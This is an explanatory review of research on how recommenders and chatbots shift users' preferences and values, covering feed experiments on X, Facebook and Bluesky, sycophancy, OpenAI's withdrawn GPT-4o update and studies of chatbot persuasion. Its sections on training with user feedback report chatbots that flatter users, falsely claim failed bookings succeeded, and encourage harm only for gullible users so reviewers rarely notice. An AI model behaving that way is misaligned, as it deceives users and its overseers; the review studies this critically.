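Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change that a system causes in its own inputs, such as a change in who uses a recommender or what its users like. Such shifts can be welcome, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by preventing collisions. But a recommender whose developers judge it by how well it predicts clicks could improve its score by making users more predictable.

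Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender of this sort. They assumed that an article in the top position always increases a reader's interest in its topic, and that readers who like that article come back more often. Adding the outer loop made the predictions more accurate and moved readers' interests faster and further. Under these assumptions, readers' interests would have changed even without the loop, so the finding concerns only the extra change. The loop increased the shift only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. At lower accuracy, it was associated with a smaller shift.

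Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that when a learner improved its surroundings, another learner would usually get the benefit. This greatly reduced the problem in the simple tests but didn't work well for the news recommender. A company that tests several versions of its software for months and keeps whichever retains the most users might also be running an outer loop, although the researchers didn't study that case.

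### Influence that raises the score and influence that is a by-product

Anything a recommender shows may affect people, whether or not the effect raises its score. To tell whether a recommender is exploiting its influence, Kasirzadeh and Evans compare it with a hypothetical second recommender that gets the same training in a world where recommendations don't affect preferences. If the two would behave differently in at least one situation, the first is exploiting its influence. Otherwise, any change in its users is a by-product.

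The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues uses "incentives for influence" more broadly. Under its definition, an objective creates such an incentive if every best strategy causes people to change differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing, whether or not that difference raises the system's score. Clickbait therefore counts even when the system optimises only for the next step. In that case, the system gains from the click, and the user's disillusionment is a by-product that would lower its score if it planned further ahead.

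The objection about short horizons is partly right. A system that looks only one step ahead can't gain by changing people's preferences if they judge its action by the preferences they had beforehand. It can gain if they judge the action afterwards, by their new preferences. Showing Bob a single conspiracy theory would then earn the system 100, compared with 10 for leaving him alone.

Developers usually collect ratings of a chatbot's reply after the rater has read it, so the chatbot can get a better rating by persuading the rater that its answer was good, even if it optimises each reply separately. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest.

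Krueger and colleagues point out that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences may still change them as a by-product. They often prefer such a system to one with an incentive to keep preferences fixed, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence. Carroll and colleagues include by-products in their definition because they doubt that accidental influence will always be harmless.

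The difference also limits what we can infer from observing users. If people's preferences shift after a year on a platform, that alone doesn't show that the platform's software gained from the shift. Researchers would also need to know whether the software scores higher with the changed users, and whether it would have made the same recommendations if they couldn't change anyone's preferences.

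## What ranking by attention does to users of social media

Much of the field research on how recommenders affect people concerns X, formerly Twitter. X ranks posts largely by predicted engagement, which includes likes, replies, reposts, clicks and time spent looking. Ziv Epstein, who led one of the studies, says in Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* that platforms use engagement because it is easy to measure.

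Engagement is evidence of revealed preference, meaning what people's behaviour suggests they want. This can differ from their stated preference, which is what they say they want when asked. For example, someone might stop to read an insulting post and then wish she hadn't seen it.

### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of preference among 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in each person's personalised feed, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

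Overall, users rated tweets from the engagement-based feed slightly higher than those from the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed, so the feed that did better on Twitter's proxy was worse at showing users the political tweets they said they wanted.

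Participants also judged the people tweeting in the engagement-based feed to be angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations across all tweets and 0.75 across political ones. The feed's tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and they left readers feeling worse about that side by 0.17. Readers reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had expected the feed to make them happier and less angry, since pleasant feelings should bring people back.

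The audit doesn't establish a Goodhart effect, because it compared one engagement-based feed with one chronological feed and didn't vary the optimisation pressure. Engagement may have been an equally poor guide to what people wanted from political tweets before anyone ranked by it. Stated preferences are also an imperfect measure of the goal, since people may give respectable-sounding answers.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports interviews with 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The interviewees blamed the ranking software for putting engagement ahead of quality. The study deliberately excluded people whose behaviour matched their stated preferences, so the interviews illustrate the gap but don't show how common it is.

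### Users' values and the reply button

Users can say whether they want to see a particular tweet without thinking about their values. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked about values directly. They surveyed 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes caring, tradition and achievement. They then used software to label the values expressed in posts. This let them compare users' values with those in posts from the accounts those users followed, and in the subset of those posts that X's "For You" feed promoted.

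Users' rankings of the values had an average correlation of 0.30 with how often the values appeared in posts from accounts they followed, but a correlation of −0.15 with how much the feed promoted each value. The feed promoted posts about obeying rules, keeping society secure and preserving tradition, and demoted posts about caring and dependability. The mismatch between users' values and what the feed promoted was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A replication found correlations of −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans, so the mismatch is well supported for Democrats but may not exist for Republicans.

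Epstein and colleagues think replies might explain this. The posts that people liked and reposted mostly fitted their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans, probably because people often reply in order to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who argued with posts she disliked could therefore have seen more of them as a result.

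The study did not test this loop causally, and its evidence on replies is thin, since only about 65 (6.8%) of the 961 acts of engagement with value labels were replies. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, offers some support for the loop in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He says that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke anger, and that X then gave predicted replies 15 times more weight on friends' posts, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If he is right, much of the problem came from how X weighted one kind of engagement, and X could fix that without giving up engagement as a proxy.

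A mismatch between a feed and a user's values also doesn't prove that she dislikes the feed. A nurse who values caring above everything else may open X to read jokes about football. The answers to Milli and colleagues' question about individual tweets are better evidence of what people want to see.

### Ranking by what people say they want

One remedy is to rank posts by users' stated preferences. Milli and colleagues simulated this by keeping the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see from the roughly 20 they had rated. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-based one.

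But it achieved this almost entirely by leaving out tweets from the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. The proportion of political tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preference might therefore make a feed more pleasant while showing people more of what they already agree with. In a variant, the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favouring the less hostile one. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share from the reader's own side.

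These simulations had few tweets to choose from, about half of them already selected for engagement. A platform could search a much larger pool for civil posts from the other side. Agan and colleagues found that on Facebook, ranking by stated preference reduced the share of posts from people of the user's own race or religion. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty is different because people still favour their own side when they stop to think.

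Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let users choose the values used to rank posts. A language model scored each post from 0 to 6 on each of Schwartz's 19 values. Users set a weight between −1 and 1 for each value, and the software multiplied each score by its weight and added the results. With a weight of 1 on caring, −0.5 on power and 0 on the rest, a post that scored 5 for caring and 2 for power would get 4 points.

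In the first experiment, the researchers ranked each of 141 users' feeds by one value at a time, chosen from those the user had rated highly in a questionnaire. Users saw the result next to X's own ranking and correctly picked the feed with more of the value in 76% of trials. In the second experiment, 250 users set the weights of the values with sliders. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, and those who changed more than one did so 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

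Among the 47 people who could adjust every slider, the order of posts in the feeds they designed had an average correlation of only 0.06 with X's order. This figure alone can't support Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' conclusion that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see, because a random shuffle would also have a correlation of about zero. Users could tell their own feeds from shuffled ones, so the sliders had a real effect, but the study didn't measure whether users preferred these feeds or would still like them after a month.

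The settings also correlated only moderately with people's answers to the values questionnaire (0.39 on average). This suggests that what people want to read is related to what they value but isn't the same.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* gives more direct evidence of a benefit. It compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they would ideally want. People were less likely to choose the ideal recommendations and enjoyed them less, but with them they felt their time was better spent and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. A video service that switched to ideal preferences might see minutes watched fall at first, even as users felt their time was better spent.

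Ranking by stated values also has risks. Epstein told 404 Media that he worries about "value echo chambers", where people see only content that matches the values they already have. Sliders that users set once and never changed could lead to reward lock-in, as with the initial-self objective.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

These studies compare feeds with what users already want or value. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested whether the feed changes users. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. The main sample had 4,965 people.

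About three quarters of them already used the algorithmic feed, so the researchers could run two experiments at once. They switched the algorithm on for some people who had been using the chronological feed and off for some of the others.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
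| Partisanship and affective polarisation | No significant change | No significant change |
| Wellbeing | No significant change | No significant change |

The figures are in standard deviations, so a shift of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of a normal distribution to about the 55th percentile. Affective polarisation is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

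Among people who started on the chronological feed, 41% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who stayed. The share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable was 25% among those who switched and 20% among those who stayed. The shift seemed to occur mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

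A small sample can't explain why switching off had no detectable effect, since that result comes from 3,759 people and the results for switching on come from only 1,206.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed more posts by political activists, fewer by news organisations and a somewhat more conservative mix of political posts. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. Someone who later returns to a chronological feed will still see posts from the accounts she followed in the meantime, so her feed and her opinions may not change back.

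The researchers checked this by examining users' chronological feeds at the end of the experiment. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed was 9 percentage points higher for those who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had stayed. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

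But the experiment didn't turn ranking on and then off again for the same people, so it supports this explanation without directly testing it. People who choose a chronological feed may also differ from those who keep the default. For example, they may want more control over what they see. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics didn't remove the difference, but the researchers couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured.

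### Facebook and YouTube

Earlier experiments had found no such effects. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, replaced the algorithmic feeds of some users with chronological ones. These users used the platforms less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their polarisation and political attitudes did not detectably change.

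In another of these experiments, which included 23,377 Facebook users, Nyhan and colleagues (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023) reduced how much users saw from sources that shared their politics. The change lasted from late September to late December 2020 and did not measurably affect polarisation either.

Research on YouTube gives little support to the idea that its recommendations lead people step by step to extreme videos. Milli and colleagues cite studies showing that viewers often reach extreme channels through subscriptions or links from other sites. In experiments by Liu and colleagues in 2025, short exposure to recommendations designed to resemble a filter bubble had limited effects on polarisation.

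### Moving hostile posts up or down

Experiments that target particular kinds of post have had more effect on polarisation. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week before the 2024 election. The extension moved posts up or down if they expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. Moving them down reduced polarisation by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale of warmth towards the two parties.

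*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. Some promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts, while others added reliable news or posts that might interest both parties. On average, the rankings narrowed the gap in users' warmth towards the two parties by 1.5 degrees and lowered the study's index of affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations.

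This effect is tiny and was one of ten main outcomes, so it may well be due to chance. But all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, and the average is consistent with Piccardi and colleagues' result. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw ordinary feeds on their phones. The effect might be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed, because people who post for attention would then have less reason to provoke.

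Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms under these rankings, especially when the software added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. They spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Stray and colleagues infer that platforms aren't always making the best available trade-off between engagement and the good of society.

### What could reconcile the results

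If Gauthier and colleagues are right about followed accounts, Meta's experiment came too late to detect the effect. Most of the users in it had been on the algorithmic feed for years, so switching it off left them with the accounts they already followed and the opinions they had already formed. This explanation would also fit a 2018 experiment in which people who left Facebook altogether became less polarised, since they no longer saw posts from the accounts they had followed.

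The outcomes also differ. Opinions about a current war or a criminal investigation probably change more easily than party loyalty, which may explain why X's algorithm changed only the opinions. But this can't explain Meta's results, which showed no change in political attitudes either.

The results on polarisation also conflict less than they seem to. Gauthier and colleagues estimated that switching the algorithm on changed partisanship and affective polarisation by −0.004 standard deviations. Their reported P value implies a margin of error of about 0.035 in either direction. An effect as small as the one Stray and colleagues found could easily fall within that margin.

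A chronological feed is also an imprecise way to reduce hostility, because it removes some angry posts that the algorithm would have promoted but brings back others that it would have buried. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the position of hostile posts, so they had a better chance of detecting the effects of those posts.

After the 2020 election, Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* shows that these changes reduced misinformation in users' feeds. People who kept the algorithm in Meta's experiment may therefore have had a version that showed them less misinformation than usual for part of the time. However, the critique concerns exposure to misinformation and doesn't establish that attitudes would otherwise have changed.

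### Engagement or the mix of posts

Even if X's algorithm changed people's opinions, optimisation for engagement may not be the reason. The algorithm changed the feed's politics, the amount of entertainment and the number of news reports at the same time. A human editor who picked the same posts for other reasons might have changed opinions just as much. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. But an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, before Elon Musk bought the platform.

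An experiment on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build feeds, comes closer to isolating the effect of ranking by engagement. William Brady, who also led the study of likes and outraged tweets, randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one limited the influence of the most extreme and prolific users. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that, compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and by up to 80% after it.

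Users of the engagement-based feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. The researchers built the feeds themselves, so a platform owner's politics can't explain these effects. Users' own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. The experiment therefore shows that ranking by engagement can change what people believe about others, but it does not show that such ranking changes what they want.

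Beliefs about others might still affect behaviour later. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* describes four experiments with 7,295 people on a simulated platform. Engagement-based ranking led participants to overestimate how normal it was to post moralised, emotional political content, and this was associated with stronger intentions to post it themselves. These intentions are weaker evidence than two months of behaviour on a real platform, where Brady and colleagues found no significant change.

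None of these studies shows that a platform gained by changing its users, as a system with an influence incentive would. X's algorithm raised engagement, but posts in the algorithmic feed averaged about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological one, so users may have engaged more because the posts were more engaging rather than because the algorithm had changed them. Researchers could test this by showing the same new posts to people who had spent seven weeks on one feed or the other. If those from the algorithmic feed engaged more, the algorithm would have made them more responsive to such posts.

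The experiments also provide little evidence about values. A user who comes to think worse of Zelensky, or starts to prioritise inflation over health care, may be applying the same standards as before to new information. Epstein and colleagues measured values, but only once, so they can't tell whether years on X had already changed users' values. Detecting such a change would require giving people the same values questionnaire before and after a randomly assigned feed, and probably waiting much longer than seven weeks.

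## What chatbots do to users' values and judgement

A chatbot writes each answer for one person, whereas a social media feed can only choose among posts that other people have written. That person may ask the chatbot what she ought to do, and it can respond to her objections. Researchers have measured people's moral judgements and values before and after conversations with chatbots, which none of the feed experiments did.

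Three claims about chatbots need separate evidence. The first is that chatbots can change people's values when instructed to. The second is that they do so as a side effect of ordinary conversation. The third and strongest is that training chatbots to satisfy users makes them change users' values, because users whose values have changed this way give higher ratings. An experiment in deliberate persuasion can support only the first claim.

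### How approval becomes a training signal

Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text and then adjust it using feedback. Traditionally, paid raters compare answers, and developers use the raters' choices to build a reward model, also called a preference model, which scores the chatbot's answers during training. Developers can also train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that these ratings are free for developers and suit their commercial interest in satisfied users.

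People can approve of an answer because it is right or because it is pleasant to hear. Studies from 2022 and 2023 found that chatbots tended to confirm what users already believed, a form of sycophancy. Training on human feedback will reinforce this tendency if raters like answers that agree with them. But Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from feedback and how much from the text the models first learned from.

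Developers usually combine several signals, so the result depends on the weight each one gets. Suppose a user asks whether to quit her job to sell candles. A candid answer scores 0.7 on the developer's main signal and 0.6 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.68 to 0.58. If they make up 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.65. The two answers tie at 40%, so a developer could raise the weight on user ratings several times without changing which answer scores higher, until one more small increase puts the flattering answer ahead.

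### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Something like this seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

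The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and because it made several changes at once, we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

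OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the users liked it. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first statement, which said the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

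OpenAI rolled back the update within days, much as Neth advises when a proxy starts to do harm, but by then it had reached a service with 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The case is good evidence that user approval can diverge from what a developer wants. It doesn't show that anyone's values changed, since the users who liked the update may always have enjoyed flattery.

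### Models trained on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested what a model learns when it is trained only to maximise user approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the chatbot held conversations, the simulated users reacted, and training made the best-rated behaviour more likely and the worst-rated less likely.

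Some simulated users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them. Others asked about politics and liked the chatbot to agree with them. It learned to do both, however extreme the users' views. Users who wanted to book a ticket couldn't see that the booking tool had failed, and the chatbot learned to tell them it had worked.

In these cases, the chatbot pleased or deceived users without needing to change what they wanted. Another setting came closer to an influence incentive. Users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, asked the chatbot for advice. Those who went ahead had a good experience, which could lead them to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. But Williams and colleagues wrote the good experience into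 the simulation, and they acknowledge that this was unrealistic.

The chatbot also learned to treat susceptible users differently from others. In one version of the setting about harmful desires, only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible. After training, the chatbot encouraged those users and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have had a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible users.

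Williams and colleagues tried to fix the problem, with mixed results. They added ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total, but this barely reduced the harmful behaviour. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. They also removed conversations that another model judged harmful. This stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

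These experiments show what models can learn if some users reward bad behaviour, but not how many real users do. They also don't test long-term influence, because the conversations lasted only one or two turns and training became unstable when the researchers tried up to ten. In a study with real people that Williams and colleagues cite, Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback could teach models to mislead raters about factual and programming questions.

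### A chatbot told to change moral judgements

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that was explicitly instructed to persuade. The final sample was 53people recruited through the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23. Participants rated eight events, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the event again.

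For four of the events, the chatbot discussed the event and tried to shift the participant's rating without saying so. If the first rating was above 5, it brought up mitigating points, such as the pressure the person was under. If it was below 5, the chatbot brought up aggravating ones, such as harm the person could have foreseen. For the other four events, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

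| What the chatbot did | First rating | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatted about something else (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The main difficulty is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where they tend to go anyway through regression to the mean. Someone who usually thinks an event deserves a 7 may happen to give it an 8, and will then probably rate it lower next time whether or not she talks to a chatbot.

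Teng and colleagues say they ruled out regression to the mean by comparing the discussed events with control events whose first ratings were on the same side of 5. Straight after the conversations, only the ratings of the discussed events had changed, so regression doesn't explain the immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, ratings also fell for control events that had started above 5, while ratings for the discussed events stayed roughly where they were after the conversations. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between the two sets had narrowed, and the check didn't compare their total change from the first rating to the last.

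The study's overall index of persuasion doesn't solve this problem. For discussed events, it counts any movement towards the middle as success for the chatbot. For control events, it counts every rise as positive and every fall as negative, so regression towards the middle from high and low ratings can cancel out. The abstract says the effect grew over the two weeks, but the differences between the immediate and later ratings weren't statistically significant.

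The immediate effect might also be explained by careful discussion of any kind softening extreme judgements, since participants spent five minutes thinking about the discussed events but not about the control ones. Choosing the direction at random would test this, because the chatbot would then sometimes have to push people away from the middle. In this study, the direction was random only when the first rating was exactly 5.

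The title refers to moral values, but the experiment measured attitudes to particular events. A participant who judges the manager less harshly after thinking about the pressure he was under may be applying the same standard as before. Her view of what he deserved may not have changed much either, since the effects on punishment ratings were small and inconsistent.

Participants rated the two kinds of chatbot equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants didn't notice the persuasion, but neither rating measures whether they did. Teng and colleagues also suggest that influence from AI may last longer than influence from people, citing a study in which conformity to other people's opinions faded within three days. Their own experiment had no human persuader, so it can't support that comparison.

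Other research provides fairly strong evidence that chatbots can change people's beliefs and opinions when instructed to. Teng and colleagues cite work by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, who found that conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and another study in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had personal information about its audience. For moral judgements, the evidence here comes from one small study of mostly young, highly educated people, which didn't measure general standards.

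### Chatbots told not to give advice

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measured values more directly and gave the chatbots no position to argue for. In each of three rounds, 200 American adults read a different dilemma from a real online post, wrote advice for the person facing it and filled in a questionnaire based on Schwartz's 19 values. One dilemma was whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner likes the city they live in now.

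Before writing their advice in the second round, 150 participants talked to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The researchers instructed the models to act as thinking partners and never recommend a decision, and didn't name any values in the instructions. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations already in the post.

Rahman and colleagues scored people's values by subtracting the average importance of social values, such as tradition and caring for others, from that of personal values, such as success and independence. Someone who averages 3.9 on personal values and 4.3 on social ones, on a scale from 1 to 6, scores −0.4. Every group's average score was slightly negative at first, meaning that it favoured social values. After the conversations, the average in each chatbot group was positive. Compared with the group that only read a summary, the shift was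 0.31 to 0.43 points, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations.

Most of this came from higher ratings for achievement and power. Participants gave their own success more weight but didn't report caring much less about other people. The three companies' models had similar effects, and participants' opinions of the chatbot didn't predict how much their values changed.

By the third round, when nobody used AI, the chatbot groups scored almost the same as the summary group. Their scores had fallen by 0.20 to 0.27 points, while the summary group's had risen by 0.11, so roughly a third of the convergence came from the summary group. Repeatedly giving advice on such dilemmas may itself make people think more about personal interests.

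The study is good evidence that a conversation can change which values people emphasise without anyone intending it, but it doesn't isolate the cause. The chatbot groups spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer on the second round, and perhaps anyone who thinks about a job offer for longer gives ambition more weight. Comparing these groups with people who talked to a human thinking partner, or who thought alone for the same amount of time, would help settle this.

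It is also unclear whether the shift affected anyone's decisions. Participants' advice resembled their own chatbot's messages more closely than messages from another participant's conversation about the same dilemma, so they had drawn on the exchange. But Rahman and colleagues didn't score whether the advice favoured personal or social interests. Since the shift faded by the next task, it looks more like a temporary change of emphasis than a new standard. The study didn't test daily chatbot use over months, which might have a different effect.

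### Sycophantic advice and relationship-seeking chatbots

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied people's real conflicts with others. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that talking to a sycophantic model made people less willing to try to repair the relationship. A user may become less willing to apologise because she is now surer that the other person was at fault. She could still value the friendship as much as before, so the finding fits a change in judgement better than a change in values.

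Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied chatbots that try to form a relationship with the user. They adjusted models' internal activity to make them more or less relationship-seeking, and ran randomised trials, some lasting four weeks, with 3,534 people. They distinguished liking (how pleasant or engaging an experience is) from wanting (the desire to continue or repeat it). People who become dependent on something can keep wanting it after they stop liking it, as when a smoker craves cigarettes she no longer enjoys.

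Kirk and colleagues found evidence that, over four weeks of using relationship-seeking chatbots, how much users wanted the chatbots began to separate from how much they liked them. Users also came to see these chatbots as relatively more like a friend than a tool, but gained no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

Using the system changed how much people wanted to use it, which is a preference shift in a fairly plain sense. This also makes return visits, a common proxy for satisfaction, less reliable, because a company could easily mistake wanting to use a chatbot for being satisfied with it. Moderately relationship-seeking chatbots had the greatest appeal and produced the most attachment, so a company that adjusted its chatbot for immediate appeal might also maximise attachment. The trials don't show that companies have done this, or that users who want a chatbot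 more have changed their wider values.

### When a change in judgement counts as distortion

Experiments can compare people with and without a chatbot, but records of ordinary use don't allow that comparison. Sharma and colleagues therefore had to define what they were looking for in a conversation. The paper's lead authors worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. By values, they mean guiding principles that apply across many situations. They consider a person's value judgement distorted if it isn't authentic to her values.

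The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. If a chatbot convinces her that the forest is scrubland when it contains endangered species, it has distorted her view of the facts. If she knows the facts and cares about the forest, but the chatbot pressures her into putting economic needs first without her realising it, it has distorted her value judgement. If her judgement is intact but the chatbot drafts a public comment that misstates it, it has distorted her action.

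A transcript rarely shows what someone's authentic values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion. For value judgements, that potential depends on how far the user lets the chatbot make moral judgements for her.

| Potential for distortion | What happens in the conversation |
|---|---|
| None | The chatbot helps the user work out her own view, or supports a judgement she has already made |
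| Mild | She occasionally asks for its verdict, usually on a minor matter |
| Moderate | She regularly asks it what is right, or it gives a very confident verdict on a major decision |
| Severe | She treats its moral judgement as better than her own in several parts of life, or relies on it throughout one very important decision |

These levels don't measure whether a user's values have changed. A user who asked 40 times whether she was a good person would be rated "severe" even if she ignored every answer. The scale can also miss the kind of sycophancy that makes people less willing to apologise, because a chatbot that only agreed with a user's own moral judgements would be rated "none".

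Sharma and colleagues used a stricter test for distortion that had actually occurred. The user must have adopted a value or moral position because of the conversation and later regretted or rejected it because of the chatbot's influence. For example, a user would meet the test if she said that the chatbot had convinced her something was right, but that she now realises she doesn't believe it.

They treat a change as legitimate development if the user thinks the chatbot's points through and comes to a view that feels like her own. Signs of this include arguing back, feeling clearer afterwards and describing the result as her own decision. They also don't count correcting a factual mistake as distortion, even if it changes her moral judgement.

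This test avoids treating every change of mind as manipulation, but it misses changes that people never come to regret. If a chatbot talked someone into caring only about money and she was pleased with the result, her case wouldn't meet the criteria. The method also detects regret only when users express it to the chatbot in the same conversation, and many people who felt it would have no reason to do that.

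### What real conversations contain

Sharma and colleagues applied these definitions to about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used one version of Claude to screen out irrelevant conversations and another to rate the rest. Over 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so this still allows a fair amount of disagreement.

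Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential to distort users' value judgements. The most common severe problem was potential distortion of users' beliefs about reality, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations, usually because the chatbot validated what they already thought. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

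Users who handed over moral judgement usually did so by asking the chatbot for it, with questions such as whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulative. The chatbot often gave a confident verdict on someone after hearing only one side, and users rarely pushed back.

The researchers found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. In the second group, some users sent messages the chatbot had written, then regretted it because the words didn't feel like their own. The researchers detected no actual distortion of value judgements in that week's conversations, but their test is demanding, so this is weak evidence that such distortion is rare.

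### Whether users reward influence

Training on satisfaction could make chatbots more likely to influence people's values if users gave higher ratings to conversations that did so. Sharma and colleagues looked for this pattern in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those with the same potential to distort value judgements or actions.

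This fits the idea that users reward chatbots for taking over their judgement. But people who ask for a verdict may just like getting a clear answer, and the researchers couldn't see how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The result also doesn't show that users gave higher ratings because their values had changed, which the model of Bob and the conspiracy theories would require.
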